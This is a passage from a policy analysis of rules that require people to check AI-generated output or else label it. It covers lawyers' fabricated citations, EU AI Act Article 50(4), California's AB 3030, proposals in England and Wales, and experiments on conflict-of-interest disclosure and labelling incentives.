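Checking AI output costs a lawyer more when she is busy. If a check saves her $1,000 on average, she will make it on an ordinary day, when the time it takes is worth $600 to her. She may skip it the night before a deadline, when those hours may be worth $1,500 because she needs them to finish another brief.

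Lawyers' own explanations support this. Pfefferkorn describes lawyers struggling with heavy caseloads, poor health or caring for relatives, and suggests that AI must look like a godsend to those without enough support. The large number of small practices in the sample fits this explanation, but most American law firms are small, so it does not prove that lawyers in small practices check less. We also do not know how many equally busy lawyers did check.

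Limited access to legal databases also makes checking harder. The lawyers in *Mata* said that their research subscription gave them limited access to federal cases. Free tools can now look up citations in court records, and Hicks describes several from the Free Law Project, the non-profit that published her article. Lack of money is therefore a weaker reason than it was in 2023 for not checking whether a case exists.

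### Real cases that don't support the argument

A lawyer can look up every citation and still file a false statement of the law. Rodriguez recommends confirming that each case exists, that it supports the point the lawyer cites it for, and that the argument makes sense. Software can do the first check in seconds, but the other two require someone to read the cases and think about them.

Brinsa's *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* describes a lawyer who learned that quotations in his brief did not exist. He removed the quotation marks but left the inaccurate descriptions of the cases, and the court ordered him to pay $2,500 himself. Ignorance is an unlikely explanation, because he chaired his firm's AI subcommittee and the firm had trained more than 200 employees. Bloomberg Law's *AI Slop Filings Show Lawyers Must Do More Than Check Citations* (2026) reports a growing number of briefs that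 have real citations and confident language, but whose lawyers seem not to have engaged with the record.

Liability may encourage this kind of partial checking. It is easy to prove that a case was invented, but a lawyer can defend a poor reading of a real case as a difference of opinion. Her responsibility share is therefore higher for invented cases, so she has more reason to look for them. If lawyers respond this way, briefs could contain fewer invented cases but be just as unreliable on the law. So far, the only evidence for such a shift is a few cases and lawyers' impressions.

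### Liability that nobody can disclaim

The lawyers' cases show that banning disclaimers does not guarantee checking. The person responsible must also know that the output may be wrong, expect to be held to account and have time to check it. The cases do not show that disclaimers are harmless, because lawyers might check much less if they could disclaim their filings, and there are no lawyers who can do so to compare them with.

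Raising the chance of detection may be a cheaper way to get lawyers to check than raising penalties. In the example, if lawyers expect courts to notice one invented case in ten, getting caught must cost them more than $60,000 before checking saves them money. If a court used software to look up every citation, that figure would fall to just over $6,000. The software would not catch a misleading account of a real case, though, so judges and opponents would still have to read the cases.

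Errors in legal filings are easier to catch than errors in most AI output, because a lawyer's opponent is paid to find fault with her brief and a judge usually reads it too. An airline passenger who gets a wrong answer from a chatbot has no such help. So if the law stopped the airline from disclaiming the chatbot's answers, the effect would depend heavily on how many of the errors were discovered.

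## How do rules work that require a label unless someone takes responsibility?

Lawyers have a professional duty to check what they file, but most deployers of AI don't. The European Union's AI Act applies a full review-or-label rule to some of them. Since August 2, 2026, Article 50(4) has required deployers to label AI text that informs the public on matters of public interest, unless the text has had human review or editorial control and someone holds editorial responsibility for publishing it.

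The article is short, and most of the detail comes from the European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), published on July 20. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the article means, so a publisher could argue for a looser reading.

### Which texts the EU rule covers

The rule covers a text only if a fairly large, open-ended group of unrelated people can read it, whether or not they have to pay. The text must also be meant to convey knowledge, facts or opinions on a subject that matters to society at large, such as politics, public health, consumer safety or the economy.

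The rule covers much more than newspapers. The Commission's examples include a lifestyle website's comparison of diets for women with a particular disease, investor information on a listed company's website, and a weather service's storm warning on social media. A newspaper that uses AI to summarise its own reporter's article about a town council also has to label the summary or review it.

However, a chatbot's answer to one user falls outside the rule, even if it summarises the news. Air Canada's chatbot would not have needed this label in the EU, although another part of Article 50 requires developers to ensure people know they are dealing with AI. A fare guide on the airline's website would probably fall outside the rule too, because the Commission excludes product descriptions unless they make claims about subjects such as health or safety. The rule also doesn't cover a consultant's advice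 to a client, a company's internal documents or fantasy novels.

The rule is mainly meant to stop AI from deceiving the public on a large scale, so it does not cover many of the errors that harm individual readers the most, such as a wrong answer about one person's refund.

Google's AI search summaries are harder to classify. Each one answers a single person's search, as a chatbot does, but people who search for the same company may see much the same text. The Commission's definition of a published text includes text that many people can read one after another, so an authority could argue that the summaries are published.

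Article 50(4) also requires labels on deep fakes, which are realistic AI images, recordings or videos that would falsely appear genuine. They need a label even if a person has reviewed them. This makes sense because an editor's approval cannot make a fake video real in the way that her corrections can make an AI article accurate.

### What counts as review

Human review means that one or more people with relevant knowledge deliberately examine the substance of the text. They must at least check its facts. A publisher can rely on editorial control instead, if an editor actually uses her power to approve, change or reject the text for reasons of substance, such as whether its sources are trustworthy.

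The Commission also lists what does not count:

- checking only spelling, grammar or other formalities
- having an editorial policy, without applying it to the text
- automated review
- quick approval by someone who has not engaged with the substance

In one of its examples, the articles still need a label even though a second AI system reviews and edits them and a human editor then gives them a superficial grammar check.

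Suppose a local news site publishes 40 AI stories a day, and a proper check of each takes half an hour. Checking them all would take 20 hours a day, the work of two and a half full-time editors. An editor who gave each story two minutes would finish in 80 minutes, but the stories would still need labels because her review would not qualify for the exception. The site could label everything, or check the ten most important stories and label the other 30. It could also claim the exception for all 40 after a sham review.

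The publisher also loses the exception if AI makes a substantive change to the text after the editor has signed it off. Otherwise an editor could approve a careful draft and leave AI to rewrite it. This condition will also affect some ordinary uses of AI, such as shortening an approved article for a phone app or adapting it for different readers, because the publisher would have to review or label each new version. An AI translation of a human journalist's article likewise needs its own review.

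The Commission is more lenient with broadcasters, newspapers and other media services that already have editorial standards, letting them rely on their existing procedures. This is reasonable where those procedures include checking facts. But a newspaper that normally prints routine stories after a quick read might argue that a quick read is enough for AI-generated ones too. The detailed definition of review will probably matter more to companies, research centres and public bodies, which often have no editorial procedures.

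### Who holds editorial responsibility

An individual, an editorial board or the publishing company can hold editorial responsibility. Whoever holds it has the final legal responsibility for publishing the text, including for its review. The Commission says the public should be able to find out who this is and how to contact them, but it accepts having this information in a website's terms and conditions.

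It does not allow the AI label to be placed in the terms, because people often don't read them. A reader should therefore be able to see at once that AI wrote an article, but may have to search the terms to find out who is responsible for it.

The publisher does not have to name the employee who did the review. It can instead name itself or give a job title, such as editor-in-chief. The American rule on audits at least identified the partner who led the work.

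EU media law defines editorial responsibility as effective control over what a service publishes, whether or not national law makes the service liable. The Commission interprets the AI Act in line with that definition, while treating the two concepts as distinct. A publisher can therefore claim the exception and still contest its civil liability if a reader sues. But it would find it harder to argue, as Google did in Munich, that readers should have checked the text themselves.

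### Records and fines

Publishers can show that they comply by following the European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-generated Content* (2026), which independent experts drafted. The code is voluntary, and about 190 organisations had signed it by the end of July, according to the Commission's *Code of Practice on AI-generated content* web page. Organisations that don't sign must show compliance another way and can expect more requests for information.

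Signatories outside the established media need a policy that gives the name, role and contact details of whoever holds editorial responsibility. The policy must also describe the signatory's procedures and staff for review. The code explicitly exempts signatories from documenting the review of individual texts.

An authority that suspects a sham review of a particular article may therefore find no record of what anyone checked. But if the news site with 40 AI stories a day claimed the exception for all of them, and its description of staffing showed only one part-time editor assigned to review, the authority could work out how little time that editor had for each story. To prove that a particular story went unchecked, it would still need other evidence, such as the document's editing history.

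The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, it is the lower of the two. A media group with a turnover of €2 billion could be fined up to €60 million, and a small publisher with a turnover of €5 million up to €150,000. Authorities can investigate on their own initiative or after a complaint. Anyone with grounds to suspect a violation can make one.

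These fines are for missing labels, whether or not the text is accurate. A publisher breaks the rule by posting an AI article with neither a review nor a label. If it labels an article full of errors, it has complied, although it may have broken other laws. According to the code, the label is meant to tell people about the content's origin, not its trustworthiness.

### Patient messages in California

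California's AB 3030, in force since January 2025, covers some of the private messages that the EU rule leaves out. Hospitals, clinics and doctors' offices that use generative AI to write to patients about their health must include a notice that AI generated the message and clear instructions for contacting a human. They can omit both if a licensed or certified health care provider has read and reviewed the message. The law exempts messages about appointments, bills and other administrative matters.

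This label is more useful to a patient than the EU's because it comes with a way to check the message. If she doubts an AI explanation of her test results, she knows whom to call. A reader who sees "AI" above a news article still has to find another source.

AB 3030's conditions for omitting the label are much looser than the EU's. The law does not define how thorough the review must be or require the reviewer to know the relevant field of medicine. As worded, it would let a nurse at a skin clinic approve a message about heart medication. The provider does not have to sign the message, record the review or accept responsibility for the content.

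Reviewers still have a reason to be careful, because they could lose their licences and medical negligence law continues to apply. But if a clinic keeps no record of who reviewed a message, a patient who receives bad advice may struggle to show that anyone read it. The state's medical boards enforce the law against doctors, and it is enforced against hospitals and clinics through the licensing system.

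### Pleadings in England and Wales

In February 2026 the Civil Justice Council, which advises on civil courts in England and Wales, proposed that lawyers should not have to declare that they used AI in certain court documents, as long as the document names the lawyer who takes professional responsibility for it. The proposal covered pleadings, which set out each side's case, and skeleton arguments, which summarise a lawyer's submissions to the judge. The final report, published in October, kept this position, according to Legal Futures' *Witnesses of fact and experts "should have to declare AI use"* (2026).

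The Civil Justice Council argued in its interim report that lawyers already have professional duties, so what matters is knowing which lawyer is responsible. It added that AI is becoming part of ordinary legal software, and it may soon be difficult to tell when a lawyer has used it. A rule requiring declarations would have to specify, for example, whether research tools count or only tools that draft text. The council was also concerned that declarations would raise more questions for the court and cause delays.

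The Civil Justice Council also worried that making lawyers name the AI tool they used might suggest that responsibility for the content had moved from the lawyer to the tool. A label intended to inform the court could then act as a disclaimer of responsibility. The final report rejected a general requirement to name tools, according to Local Government Lawyer's *Civil Justice Council calls for new practice direction on AI use* (2026).

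The spread of AI through legal software is probably the best argument against declarations. If nine in ten filings carried one, a judge who checked only those filings would do only a tenth less work than if she checked them all. The declaration would also not show whether the lawyer had verified the citations, which is what the judge needs to know.

The law firm Weightmans reports in *Civil Justice Council signals pragmatic approach to AI in court documents* (2026) that most respondents to the consultation thought existing duties were sufficient for pleadings. That is not strong independent support, because lawyers would have had to make the declarations themselves, including those at Weightmans, which took part in the consultation.

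Under the EU rule, a publisher can avoid reviewing an article by labelling it. A lawyer in England cannot avoid review this way, because her duty to the court applies whether or not she says she used AI. The law firm Garfield Law already uses AI to produce simple court documents. Its regulator agreed to this on condition that named solicitors remained accountable, and a human lawyer oversees all the documents.

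The weakness of the council's approach is that it relies on duties that some lawyers already neglect. The lawyer's name shows whom to punish, but not whether she checked anything. The final report recommends a new practice direction, meaning instructions that supplement the court rules. It would combine the courts' existing requirements on accuracy and verification and explain the current penalties (Carolino, 2026, *Report addresses AI use to prepare documents in UK civil proceedings*). This might help lawyers who don't know that AI invents cases, but probably not those who know and take the risk anyway.

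The approach also does little about people who represent themselves, because they have no professional duties. The working group's remit did not cover them, although they account for most of the American cases in Charlotin's database. The interim report suggested that a declaration might at least alert the judge to possible errors, though litigants could ignore the requirement. The final report recommends that the council and the committee that writes the court rules address the issue urgently.

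### Witnesses and experts

The council is stricter about witness statements. Under its final recommendations, a witness of fact (someone who gives evidence about what they saw or did) would have to declare that AI had not "generated or influenced" the substance of the statement. The declaration would not ban any particular tool, so a witness could still use transcription software, for example.

For a witness statement, a lawyer's willingness to take responsibility does not replace a declaration. A lawyer can check a citation by looking up the case, but only the witness knows what she remembers. Suppose she says, "I think the car was going quite fast," and AI changes this to "The car was travelling at excessive speed." She now sounds more certain and appears to be judging the driver. The interim report warned that AI-assisted statements could mislead the court unless lawyers had to keep notes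 or recordings of their interviews with witnesses.

In February, the council had proposed that lawyers make this declaration for witness statements used at trial. Under the final report, the witness makes it instead. She is the best judge of whether the words are her own, but she may not know what her solicitor's software did to an earlier draft.

Expert witnesses could still use AI to produce the substance of their reports, but they would have to say so in enough detail for the other side and the court to test the evidence. This declaration is useful because an opposing expert who knows that AI analysed the data can repeat the analysis or question the choice of tool. In a 2025 survey of 525 experts, 20% said they had used AI in their work as expert witnesses.

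### American courts that require a declaration as well as a check

Some courts in the United States require lawyers to disclose that they used AI even if they have checked the result. The Civil Justice Council quotes an order that José Arteaga, a magistrate judge in the Eastern District of Pennsylvania, issued in May 2025. Anyone who uses generative AI to prepare a filing in one of his cases must do four things:

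1. disclose that they used it
2. identify which parts of the document contain AI content
3. name the tool and explain how they used it
4. certify that they have verified every citation to the law or the record

The order covers lawyers and people who represent themselves. Anyone who disobeys it may face a fine, referral to the state bar or another sanction.

The Northern District of Texas has a simpler rule that requires only disclosure. A party that uses generative AI to prepare a brief must disclose this on the first page, and the judge can order the party to identify which parts AI wrote. The duty to check comes from Rule 11. The Supreme Court of New South Wales puts more emphasis on checking, and requires a lawyer who uses AI to prepare written submissions to state in them that the citations exist, are accurate and are relevant to the case. Singapore's courts do not require a declaration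 in advance, but can ask a lawyer who has used AI to declare that she followed their guidance.

Arteaga's certification adds little to the duties lawyers already have under Rule 11. But it specifies exactly what they must check, which makes ignorance a less plausible excuse. If a citation is invented, the lawyer has also made a specific false statement to the court, which is easier to prove than a lack of reasonable care.

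These orders create different incentives from the EU rule. A European publisher has a reason to check its AI article, because it can then drop the label. A lawyer in Arteaga's court has to disclose her use of AI however carefully she checked. If she thinks the disclosure will make the judge or her client suspicious, she can avoid it only by not using AI or by hiding that she did. Unlike the publisher, though, she cannot get out of checking by adding a label. An order that required only the certification, for every filing, would avoid penalising honest users of AI and would not depend on a definition of AI.

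### New York's bill on AI news

As introduced, New York's FAIR News Act would have required human oversight of AI systems in newsrooms as well as labels for readers. It also included protections for journalists' jobs and sources. The final version covers only labels, according to the Ethics and Journalism Initiative's *New York's FAIR News Act Would Legislate AI Guidelines for Journalists* (2026). It would require news organisations to label content "substantially composed, authored, or otherwise created" by AI.

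Both chambers passed the bill in June 2026 and sent it to Governor Hochul (Cox, 2026, *New York Legislature Passes Bill Requiring Disclosure Of AI-Generated News*). It was not yet law in late July. Unions representing journalists, writers and actors supported it.

Under the bill, news organisations would not have to label content that is eligible for copyright registration, according to The Post-Journal's *FAIR News Act Heads to Hochul for Signature* (2026). This exception does not depend on whether anyone checked the content. American copyright law protects only what a human author has contributed, and verifying a fact is not authorship. An editor who confirmed every sentence of an AI article without changing a word would apparently still have to label it, while one who thoroughly rewrote the article for style without checking any of its facts might not.

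The exception therefore encourages publishers to rewrite articles, which may make them more interesting but not necessarily more accurate. It could suit the unions, since publishers who wanted to avoid the label would need writers. The EU's exception would be a better model for legislators who wanted to encourage verification.

### How the rules compare

The table compares the four sets of requirements under which a person must check AI output, either in every case or to avoid a label. The row for England and Wales describes the council's recommendations for pleadings and skeleton arguments.

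| Rule | Trigger | Review required | Named person | Proof | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU, Article 50(4) | AI text that informs the public on a matter of public interest | Only to avoid the label; must include fact-checking | The person, post or company with editorial responsibility | Under the code, a policy and a description of staffing, but no record of each review | Up to €15 million or 3% of turnover, whichever is higher (lower for smaller companies) |
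| California, AB 3030 | AI message to a patient about their health | Only to avoid the label; a licensed or certified provider must read and review the message | None | None specified | Action by a medical board or under the licensing rules |
| England and Wales, proposed | Any pleading or skeleton argument, with or without AI | Always, under lawyers' existing duties | The lawyer who takes professional responsibility | The lawyer's name on the document | Existing sanctions, from public criticism to contempt proceedings |
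| Judge Arteaga's order, Pennsylvania | Any filing prepared with generative AI | Always, for every citation; disclosure is still necessary | The lawyer or party who files | A certification that they verified each citation | Fine, referral to the state bar or another sanction |

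## Does the choice between a label and responsibility lead to real review?

Under the EU rule, a publisher can drop the AI label from an article if someone reviews the text and takes editorial responsibility for it. This gives the publisher a reason to review, but it would be cheaper to publish the article unreviewed with a label, or to drop the label after a sham review. The publisher's choice will depend on how many readers a label would drive away and how likely the authorities are to catch a sham review.

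### What each option costs

Suppose a publisher expects to pay €40 in liability for errors in an unreviewed AI article. A proper review costs €60 and cuts this to €10. With no labelling rule, the publisher would skip the review, because it would be spending €60 to save €30. But if the publisher bears only two-fifths of the loss from its errors, the review cuts the total expected loss from €100 to €25. Skipping it saves the publisher €30 but leaves society as a whole €15 worse off, because the €60 review would have prevented €75 in expected losses.

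Under a review-or-label rule, a labelled article loses some readers, which costs the publisher an amount *s*. A sham review carries an expected fine *f*, which is the size of the fine multiplied by the chance of having to pay it.

| Option | Cost if the label leaves liability in place | Cost if the label removes liability |
|---|---|---|
| Review the article and publish it without a label | €70 | €70 |
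| Label it without reviewing it | €40 + *s* | *s* |
| Drop the label after a sham review | €40 + *f* | €40 + *f* |

If the publisher remains liable despite the label, it prefers reviewing to labelling when the label costs it more than €30. A sham review costs the publisher more than a real one if the expected fine is €50 (€90 in total), but less if the expected fine is €5 (€45 in total).

Real review, which costs €30, is therefore the cheapest option only if the label and the expected fine would each cost the publisher more than that. If nobody investigates sham reviews, a label that drives away many readers only gives the publisher more reason to fake a review.

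If the label also removes liability, the publisher will review only when the label would cost it more than €70 in lost readers. If the label removes half the liability, the threshold is €50. A label could plausibly reduce liability, because OpenAI's warnings helped it in *Walters* even against someone who had never agreed to its terms, and a publisher could argue that an AI label put readers on notice too. Legislators could prevent this by stating that the label has no effect on liability.

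Greater liability would reduce the need for an unpopular label and large fines. If the publisher bore four-fifths of the loss instead of two-fifths, a review would save it €60, exactly what the review costs. A slightly unpopular label and a small expected fine would then be enough to make review worthwhile.

### What a label costs in trust

Most of the evidence on labels concerns trust. *The Transparency Dilemma* (Schilke and Reimann, 2025) tested how people react when someone discloses using AI, in tasks ranging from communication to art. Students trusted a professor 16% less after learning that he or she used AI for grading, according to the University of Arizona's *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows*. Investors trusted firms 18% less when their advertisements disclosed AI use, and clients trusted graphic designers 20% less when the designers disclosed it. Trust fell whether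 disclosure was voluntary or mandatory.

News labels have a similar effect. *AI disclosure dilemma*, from the University of Virginia's Darden School of Business, describes two experiments with more than 4,000 people. Participants trusted a story 7 to 14 percentage points less when it was labeled "AI-generated", whether or not the story was true.

These experiments did not measure how many readers a publisher would lose by adding the label, though. If the loss matched the fall in trust, at 7% to 14% of an article's readers, it would cost the publisher €30 only if the article earned about €210 to €430. An investigation or a popular column might earn that much, but a routine AI story on a local news site probably earns far less. People also keep reading things they don't fully trust, so the loss could be even smaller.

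A label on messages to patients may do clinics almost no harm. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* (Hu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which 1,455 people compared replies written by doctors with AI replies that doctors had lightly edited. People preferred the AI replies whether or not they knew the source, and knowing it reduced their satisfaction only slightly. A patient is also unlikely to change clinics over a notice at the bottom of a message. If clinics in California review AI messages carefully, they probably do so because of their other duties to patients rather than to avoid the label.

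### Whether the cost falls as labels spread

Nobody knows whether people will get used to AI labels. The University of Arizona's *Being honest about using AI work makes people trust you less* says that disclosure may seem less suspect as AI becomes more common and more reliable. In its data, disclosure reduced trust even among people who used AI often, which suggests that familiarity alone won't remove the effect. But the effect was smaller among people who liked technology and thought AI was accurate, so it may shrink as AI becomes more accurate.

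The cost of a label also depends on what other publishers do. A reader who dislikes AI articles can leave the only local news site that labels them, but if every site does, she has no unlabelled site to switch to. Suppose the label costs a publisher €40 while labels are rare, and the expected fine for a sham is €50. Reviewing costs €70 in total and labelling €80, so the publisher reviews. If labels spread and the label's cost falls to €20, the total for labelling drops to €60, and the publisher labels instead of reviewing. This may in turn lower the cost of a label for the next publisher. A rule could produce a lot of review in its first year and much less later.

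Schilke and Reimann also found that people lost more trust in someone when a third party exposed their use of AI than when they disclosed it themselves. A publisher considering a sham review therefore risks losing readers' trust as well as being fined. But a publisher that reviewed an article properly and lawfully left off the label faces some of the same risk, because readers who learn that AI wrote the article may still feel deceived. Such a publisher may label its reviewed articles too, to be safe, which would make the label an even weaker sign of whether anyone had checked the text.

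### Disclosing a problem that cannot be avoided

The label could affect the publisher's behavior as well as the readers'. The best evidence on this comes from experiments on conflicts of interest, in which an adviser gains by giving a client bad advice.

Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005), in *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, had students estimate the value of coins in six jars. Cain's dissertation of the same name describes the design. The 147 participants were either estimators, who saw each jar from about three feet away for ten seconds, or advisers, who could examine the jars closely and knew that each held between $10 and $30. Advisers wrote down a suggested value for each jar, and the experimenter passed it to an estimator, who earned up to $5 for an accurate estimate.

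Some advisers also earned more when the estimator's answer was accurate. The others earned more when it was too high, and could not opt out. For half of these conflicted advisers, the estimator saw a note under the suggestion, in large, bold type, explaining how the adviser earned money. Advisers also gave private estimates of their own, with a bonus for accuracy, so the researchers could see how much each one exaggerated.

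| What the adviser earned money for | Average suggestion | Amount above the adviser's private estimate | Estimator's average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| An accurate estimate | $16.48 | $0.82 | $5.25 |
| A high estimate, not disclosed | $20.16 | $3.32 | $5.14 |
| A high estimate, disclosed | $24.16 | $7.10 | $6.69 |

Advisers who knew that the estimator would see the note exaggerated about twice as much. Estimators made some allowance for this, but not enough. Disclosure raised the average suggestion by $4, while the gap between suggestion and estimate grew by less than $2.50. Estimators made larger errors and apparently earned less, while advisers earned more, although the differences in earnings fell just short of statistical significance.

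The jars were a poor test in one respect, because everyone tended to underestimate them and an inflated suggestion was sometimes closer to the truth than an honest one. Cain and his colleagues therefore ran a second experiment with 261 people and four Pittsburgh houses, which had sold for about $190,000 on average. Advisers with an incentive to be accurate suggested about $204,000. Those with an incentive to inflate the estimate suggested $236,000 when their conflict of interest was secret and $255,000 when they had to disclose it in their own handwriting.

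The researchers offer two explanations. An adviser who expects the client to discount her advice may exaggerate to compensate, which they compare to yelling louder at someone who is covering their ears. She may also feel less guilty about misleading a client who has had fair warning, which they call moral licensing. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore report further experiments on both mechanisms in *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (2011).

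Only moral licensing carries over well to AI. A news site saves money by not checking its articles, but it gains nothing from the errors themselves and has no reason to make its articles less accurate because readers distrust them. A label, or a warning such as "can make mistakes", could make an editor more comfortable with skipping the checks, because she has told readers what they are getting. This would reduce checking even if the notice had no legal effect and every reader ignored it.

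Disclosure can also weaken the effect of reputation. *Keeping a Clean Reputation* describes another experiment with jars, in which clients rated their advisers. Concern for these ratings led advisers to exaggerate less, but only when they did not have to disclose their conflict of interest. When disclosure led clients to expect self-serving advice, advisers gave it. This is worrying when deployers disclaim responsibility, because reputation is then their main remaining reason to check the AI's output.

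Sah (2019), in *Conflict of interest disclosure as a reminder of professional norms*, found that disclosure could reduce bias as well as increase it, depending on whether advisers saw the setting as one where clients come first or one where people look after themselves. On that evidence, an AI notice might make a doctor more careful with a patient's message but a car dealer less careful with a quote.

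### Having nothing to declare

*Nothing to Declare* (Sah and Loewenstein, 2014) tested what happens when advisers can get rid of their conflict of interest, which the advisers with the coin jars could not do. Clients had to estimate how many dots in a large grid were filled in. They saw only a small corner of the grid, while the adviser knew the exact number.

In a first version, every adviser earned more if the client guessed too high. Disclosure again made matters worse, with advisers exaggerating by 92 dots on average when they had to disclose the conflict and by 29 when they didn't.

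The researchers then let 101 advisers choose how to earn their money. An adviser could take $5 if the client's guess was accurate, which removed the conflict, or $10 if the guess was at least 100 dots too high. The $10 deal was chosen by 63% of advisers whose choice would stay secret and 33% of those who would have to disclose it. Average exaggeration fell from 62 dots to 8, and the share of clients who guessed correctly rose from 14% to 35%.

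Advisers who rejected a conflict of interest gave up money to do so, earning $1.79 on average compared with $3.33 for those who accepted it. Most of those who rejected it gave an ethical reason. Among advisers who accepted the conflict, those who disclosed it did not exaggerate significantly more than those who didn't, perhaps because people find it harder to feel innocent about a conflict they chose.

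A third experiment, with 248 university alumni as advisers, gave a similar result. When nothing would be disclosed, 39% of advisers took the conflicted deal, compared with 16% when disclosure was compulsory. When advisers could choose whether to disclose, and the client would learn if they had declined, about 24% took it. Every adviser in this last group who turned the deal down chose to tell the client they had.

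A review-or-label rule works in much the same way. The publisher must either review the AI output or disclose something unflattering, so the rule can succeed even if readers make no good use of the label. This is encouraging, since the experiments on warnings suggest that readers rarely do.

Such a rule is likely to fail where disclosure is unavoidable. A newspaper can review an article before publishing it, but an airline cannot have an employee read each answer from its live chatbot without losing most of the benefit of having one. The airline has to display the AI notice whatever it does, so it is in the same position as the advisers with the coin jars.

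### How far the comparison holds

Avoiding a label is harder than avoiding a conflict of interest was in the dot experiment. An adviser in that experiment only had to choose a different deal once, giving up about $1.50, while a publisher has to pay for a review of every article.

Advisers in the experiment also couldn't falsely deny a conflict of interest, because the researchers controlled the payments. A publisher, however, can leave off the label after a sham review, and readers can't tell it from a real one. This is probably the most important difference, because it means the experiment's results apply only where someone enforces the rule.

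Most people would also be ashamed to admit a conflict of interest, because it means they stand to gain from misleading the client. Using AI to write a weather report is not shameful in the same way, and will become less so if everyone does it. *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?* (Cain and Banker, 2020) makes a related criticism of experiments in which disclosure helps. It argues that disclosure works best when the experiment makes it unrealistically clear that the adviser is lying on purpose. A publisher that believes its AI is accurate won't feel that it is deceiving anyone.

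Advisers who gave up the conflict got some credit for it. In the third experiment, clients whose advisers had to disclose rated their trust in the advice at 3.91 out of 5 when the adviser had no conflict and 2.86 when there was one. Without disclosure, clients' trust did not differ significantly between the two kinds of adviser. Under Article 50(4), a publisher that reviews an AI article leaves off the label, so the reader can't tell that anyone reviewed it. A line such as "Drafted with AI and checked by our health editor, who is responsible for it" would be closer to what worked in the experiment, but it might lose some readers because it admits to using AI. Sah and Feiler (2020) studied this problem in *Conflict of Interest Disclosure With High-Quality Advice*, which reports six experiments where advisers who gave good advice still faced a "disclosure penalty" for admitting a conflict.

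### The bakeries that added sesame

Food labelling shows what can go wrong when a label is cheaper for a company than a precaution. In the United States, "may contain nuts" labels are voluntary. A shopper cannot learn from the label how likely contamination is or what the manufacturer did to prevent it. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) does not accept the label as a substitute for good manufacturing practice, but a shopper cannot see whether the manufacturer is using it as one.

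On January 1, 2023, the FASTER Act made sesame the ninth major allergen that American food makers must declare. This was difficult for bakeries because sesame seeds stick to equipment. Baking Business' *Cooperative approach required for sesame seed labeling rule challenges* reports that bakers struggle to remove every trace from a production line, even with vigorous cleaning.

Allergic Living's *Bread Suppliers 'Adding Sesame' as Seed Becomes Top Allergen* (2022) describes bakeries that found it cheaper to add sesame to breads that had never contained it and list it as an ingredient. As a result, a law meant to protect people with a sesame allergy led them to lose products they had been eating safely.

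Adding sesame to a food and declaring it on the label is legal. Califf (2023), in *An Update on Sesame Allergen Labeling on Food Packages*, wrote as head of the FDA that the agency did not support the practice because it reduced the choice of safe foods. A critic quoted in Allergic Living's *FDA Criticized for Response to Bakers Adding Sesame Allergen* (2023) replied that this statement did little to discourage it. Other manufacturers responded as Congress had hoped, and Califf reported that a number of them had set aside buildings or equipment as sesame-free. He did not give figures for how many manufacturers added sesame or how many set aside sesame-free space or equipment.

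The bakeries' decision fits the publisher's model. Few customers are allergic to sesame, so the label loses a bakery very little business, while cleaning costs money after every production run. Once the label is on the packet, the bakery has no reason to keep sesame out of the bread.

A publisher could reason the same way. Suppose a journalist writes most of an article, and AI adds a background section that nobody has time to review. If the publisher has to label the whole article because of that section, keeping AI out of the rest would not avoid the label, so the publisher might as well use AI for all of it. A rule could discourage this by letting the publisher label only the unreviewed section.

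### Why companies changed their products to avoid a cancer warning

California's Proposition 65 had a better result. The state keeps a list of about 900 chemicals that cause cancer, birth defects or reproductive harm, and companies must warn people about products that could expose them to harmful amounts. The warnings are so common that many people make fun of them. The New Lede's *Postcard from California* (2025) quotes a law firm's complaint that "when everything is unsafe, consumers stop caring", and a Harvard paper that said the warnings fail to distinguish serious dangers ("wolves") from minor ones ("puppies").

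Companies seem to have cared more than consumers did. Silent Spring Institute's *Companies quietly switching out toxic product ingredients in response to California law* (2025) summarises a study based on interviews with 32 business leaders at large manufacturers and retailers. Of these, 78% said the law had prompted businesses to reformulate products. Among the manufacturers, 63% said it also led them to reformulate products sold outside California. The interviewees were extremely reluctant to put the word "cancer" on a product, and reformulating also protected them from lawsuits.

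Thirty-two anonymous interviews can't show how much the law achieved, and business leaders have an obvious reason to say they removed the toxic ingredients. But there is also some physical evidence. Levels of certain chemicals in people's bodies fell after California listed them, in the state and nationwide, according to Silent Spring Institute's *People's exposure to toxic chemicals declined in the U.S* (2024). Other regulations and market changes probably account for part of the decline.

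Proposition 65 shows that a label most readers ignore can still change what companies do. It had several advantages that an AI label lacks, however:

- "Cancer" frightens every customer, while "AI" bothers some of them.
- A company reformulates a shampoo once. If that costs $50,000 and the company sells a million bottles, it comes to five cents a bottle. A publisher has to review each new article from scratch.
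- A laboratory can measure how much of a chemical is in the bottle. No test of a finished article can show whether an editor checked it.
- Private groups can sue over a missing warning in California, and many do. Under the AI Act, they can complain to an authority, but only the authority can impose the fine.

AI text looks more like bread than shampoo in the cost of the precaution and the mildness of the label. Legislators can't do much about either, but they could make sham review easier to detect and let more people take action against it.

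### The expected fine for a sham review

If a publisher thinks it has a one in 1,000 chance of paying a €5,000 fine, the fine's expected cost is €5. At one in 100, it is €50. In the example, that increase is enough to make the publisher do the review instead of faking it.

For a small publisher, even the maximum fine under the AI Act may be too low to deter sham reviews. Take a local news site that publishes 40 AI stories a day and has a turnover of €5 million. If each sham review saves it €30, it saves about €438,000 a year, while its maximum fine is €150,000. The site would still save money if it paid that fine every year, though an authority might impose more than one fine, and the publicity could drive readers away. For a media group whose maximum fine is €60 million, a 1% chance of paying it each year has an expected cost of €600,000, as much as the group would save from 20,000 sham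 reviews.

Article 50(4) has applied for only four months, which is too short to show how publishers are responding. California's rule on patient messages is almost two years old but has produced little evidence either. AI Law Wiki's *California AB 3030* (2026) had identified no major litigation by May 2026. An article on LexBlog urged health care companies to make sure that clinicians' review did not become a "rubber stamp".

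The lack of lawsuits could mean that clinics are complying. It could also mean that nobody can tell when they aren't, since a patient who receives a message without a notice doesn't know that AI drafted it.

### How carefully clinicians read AI drafts

Hospitals began testing AI-drafted replies to patients before AB 3030 took effect, so researchers have some idea of what clinicians do with the drafts. In most of these trials, the software shows a draft beside the patient's message, and the clinician can edit it, send it or start again.

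In the live trials that Hu and colleagues review, clinicians used between 12% and 36% of the drafts. In one trial, only 2.6% of drafts went out with little or no editing. In another, doctors who had drafts spent more time reading and no less time replying, which suggests they were not simply clicking "send".

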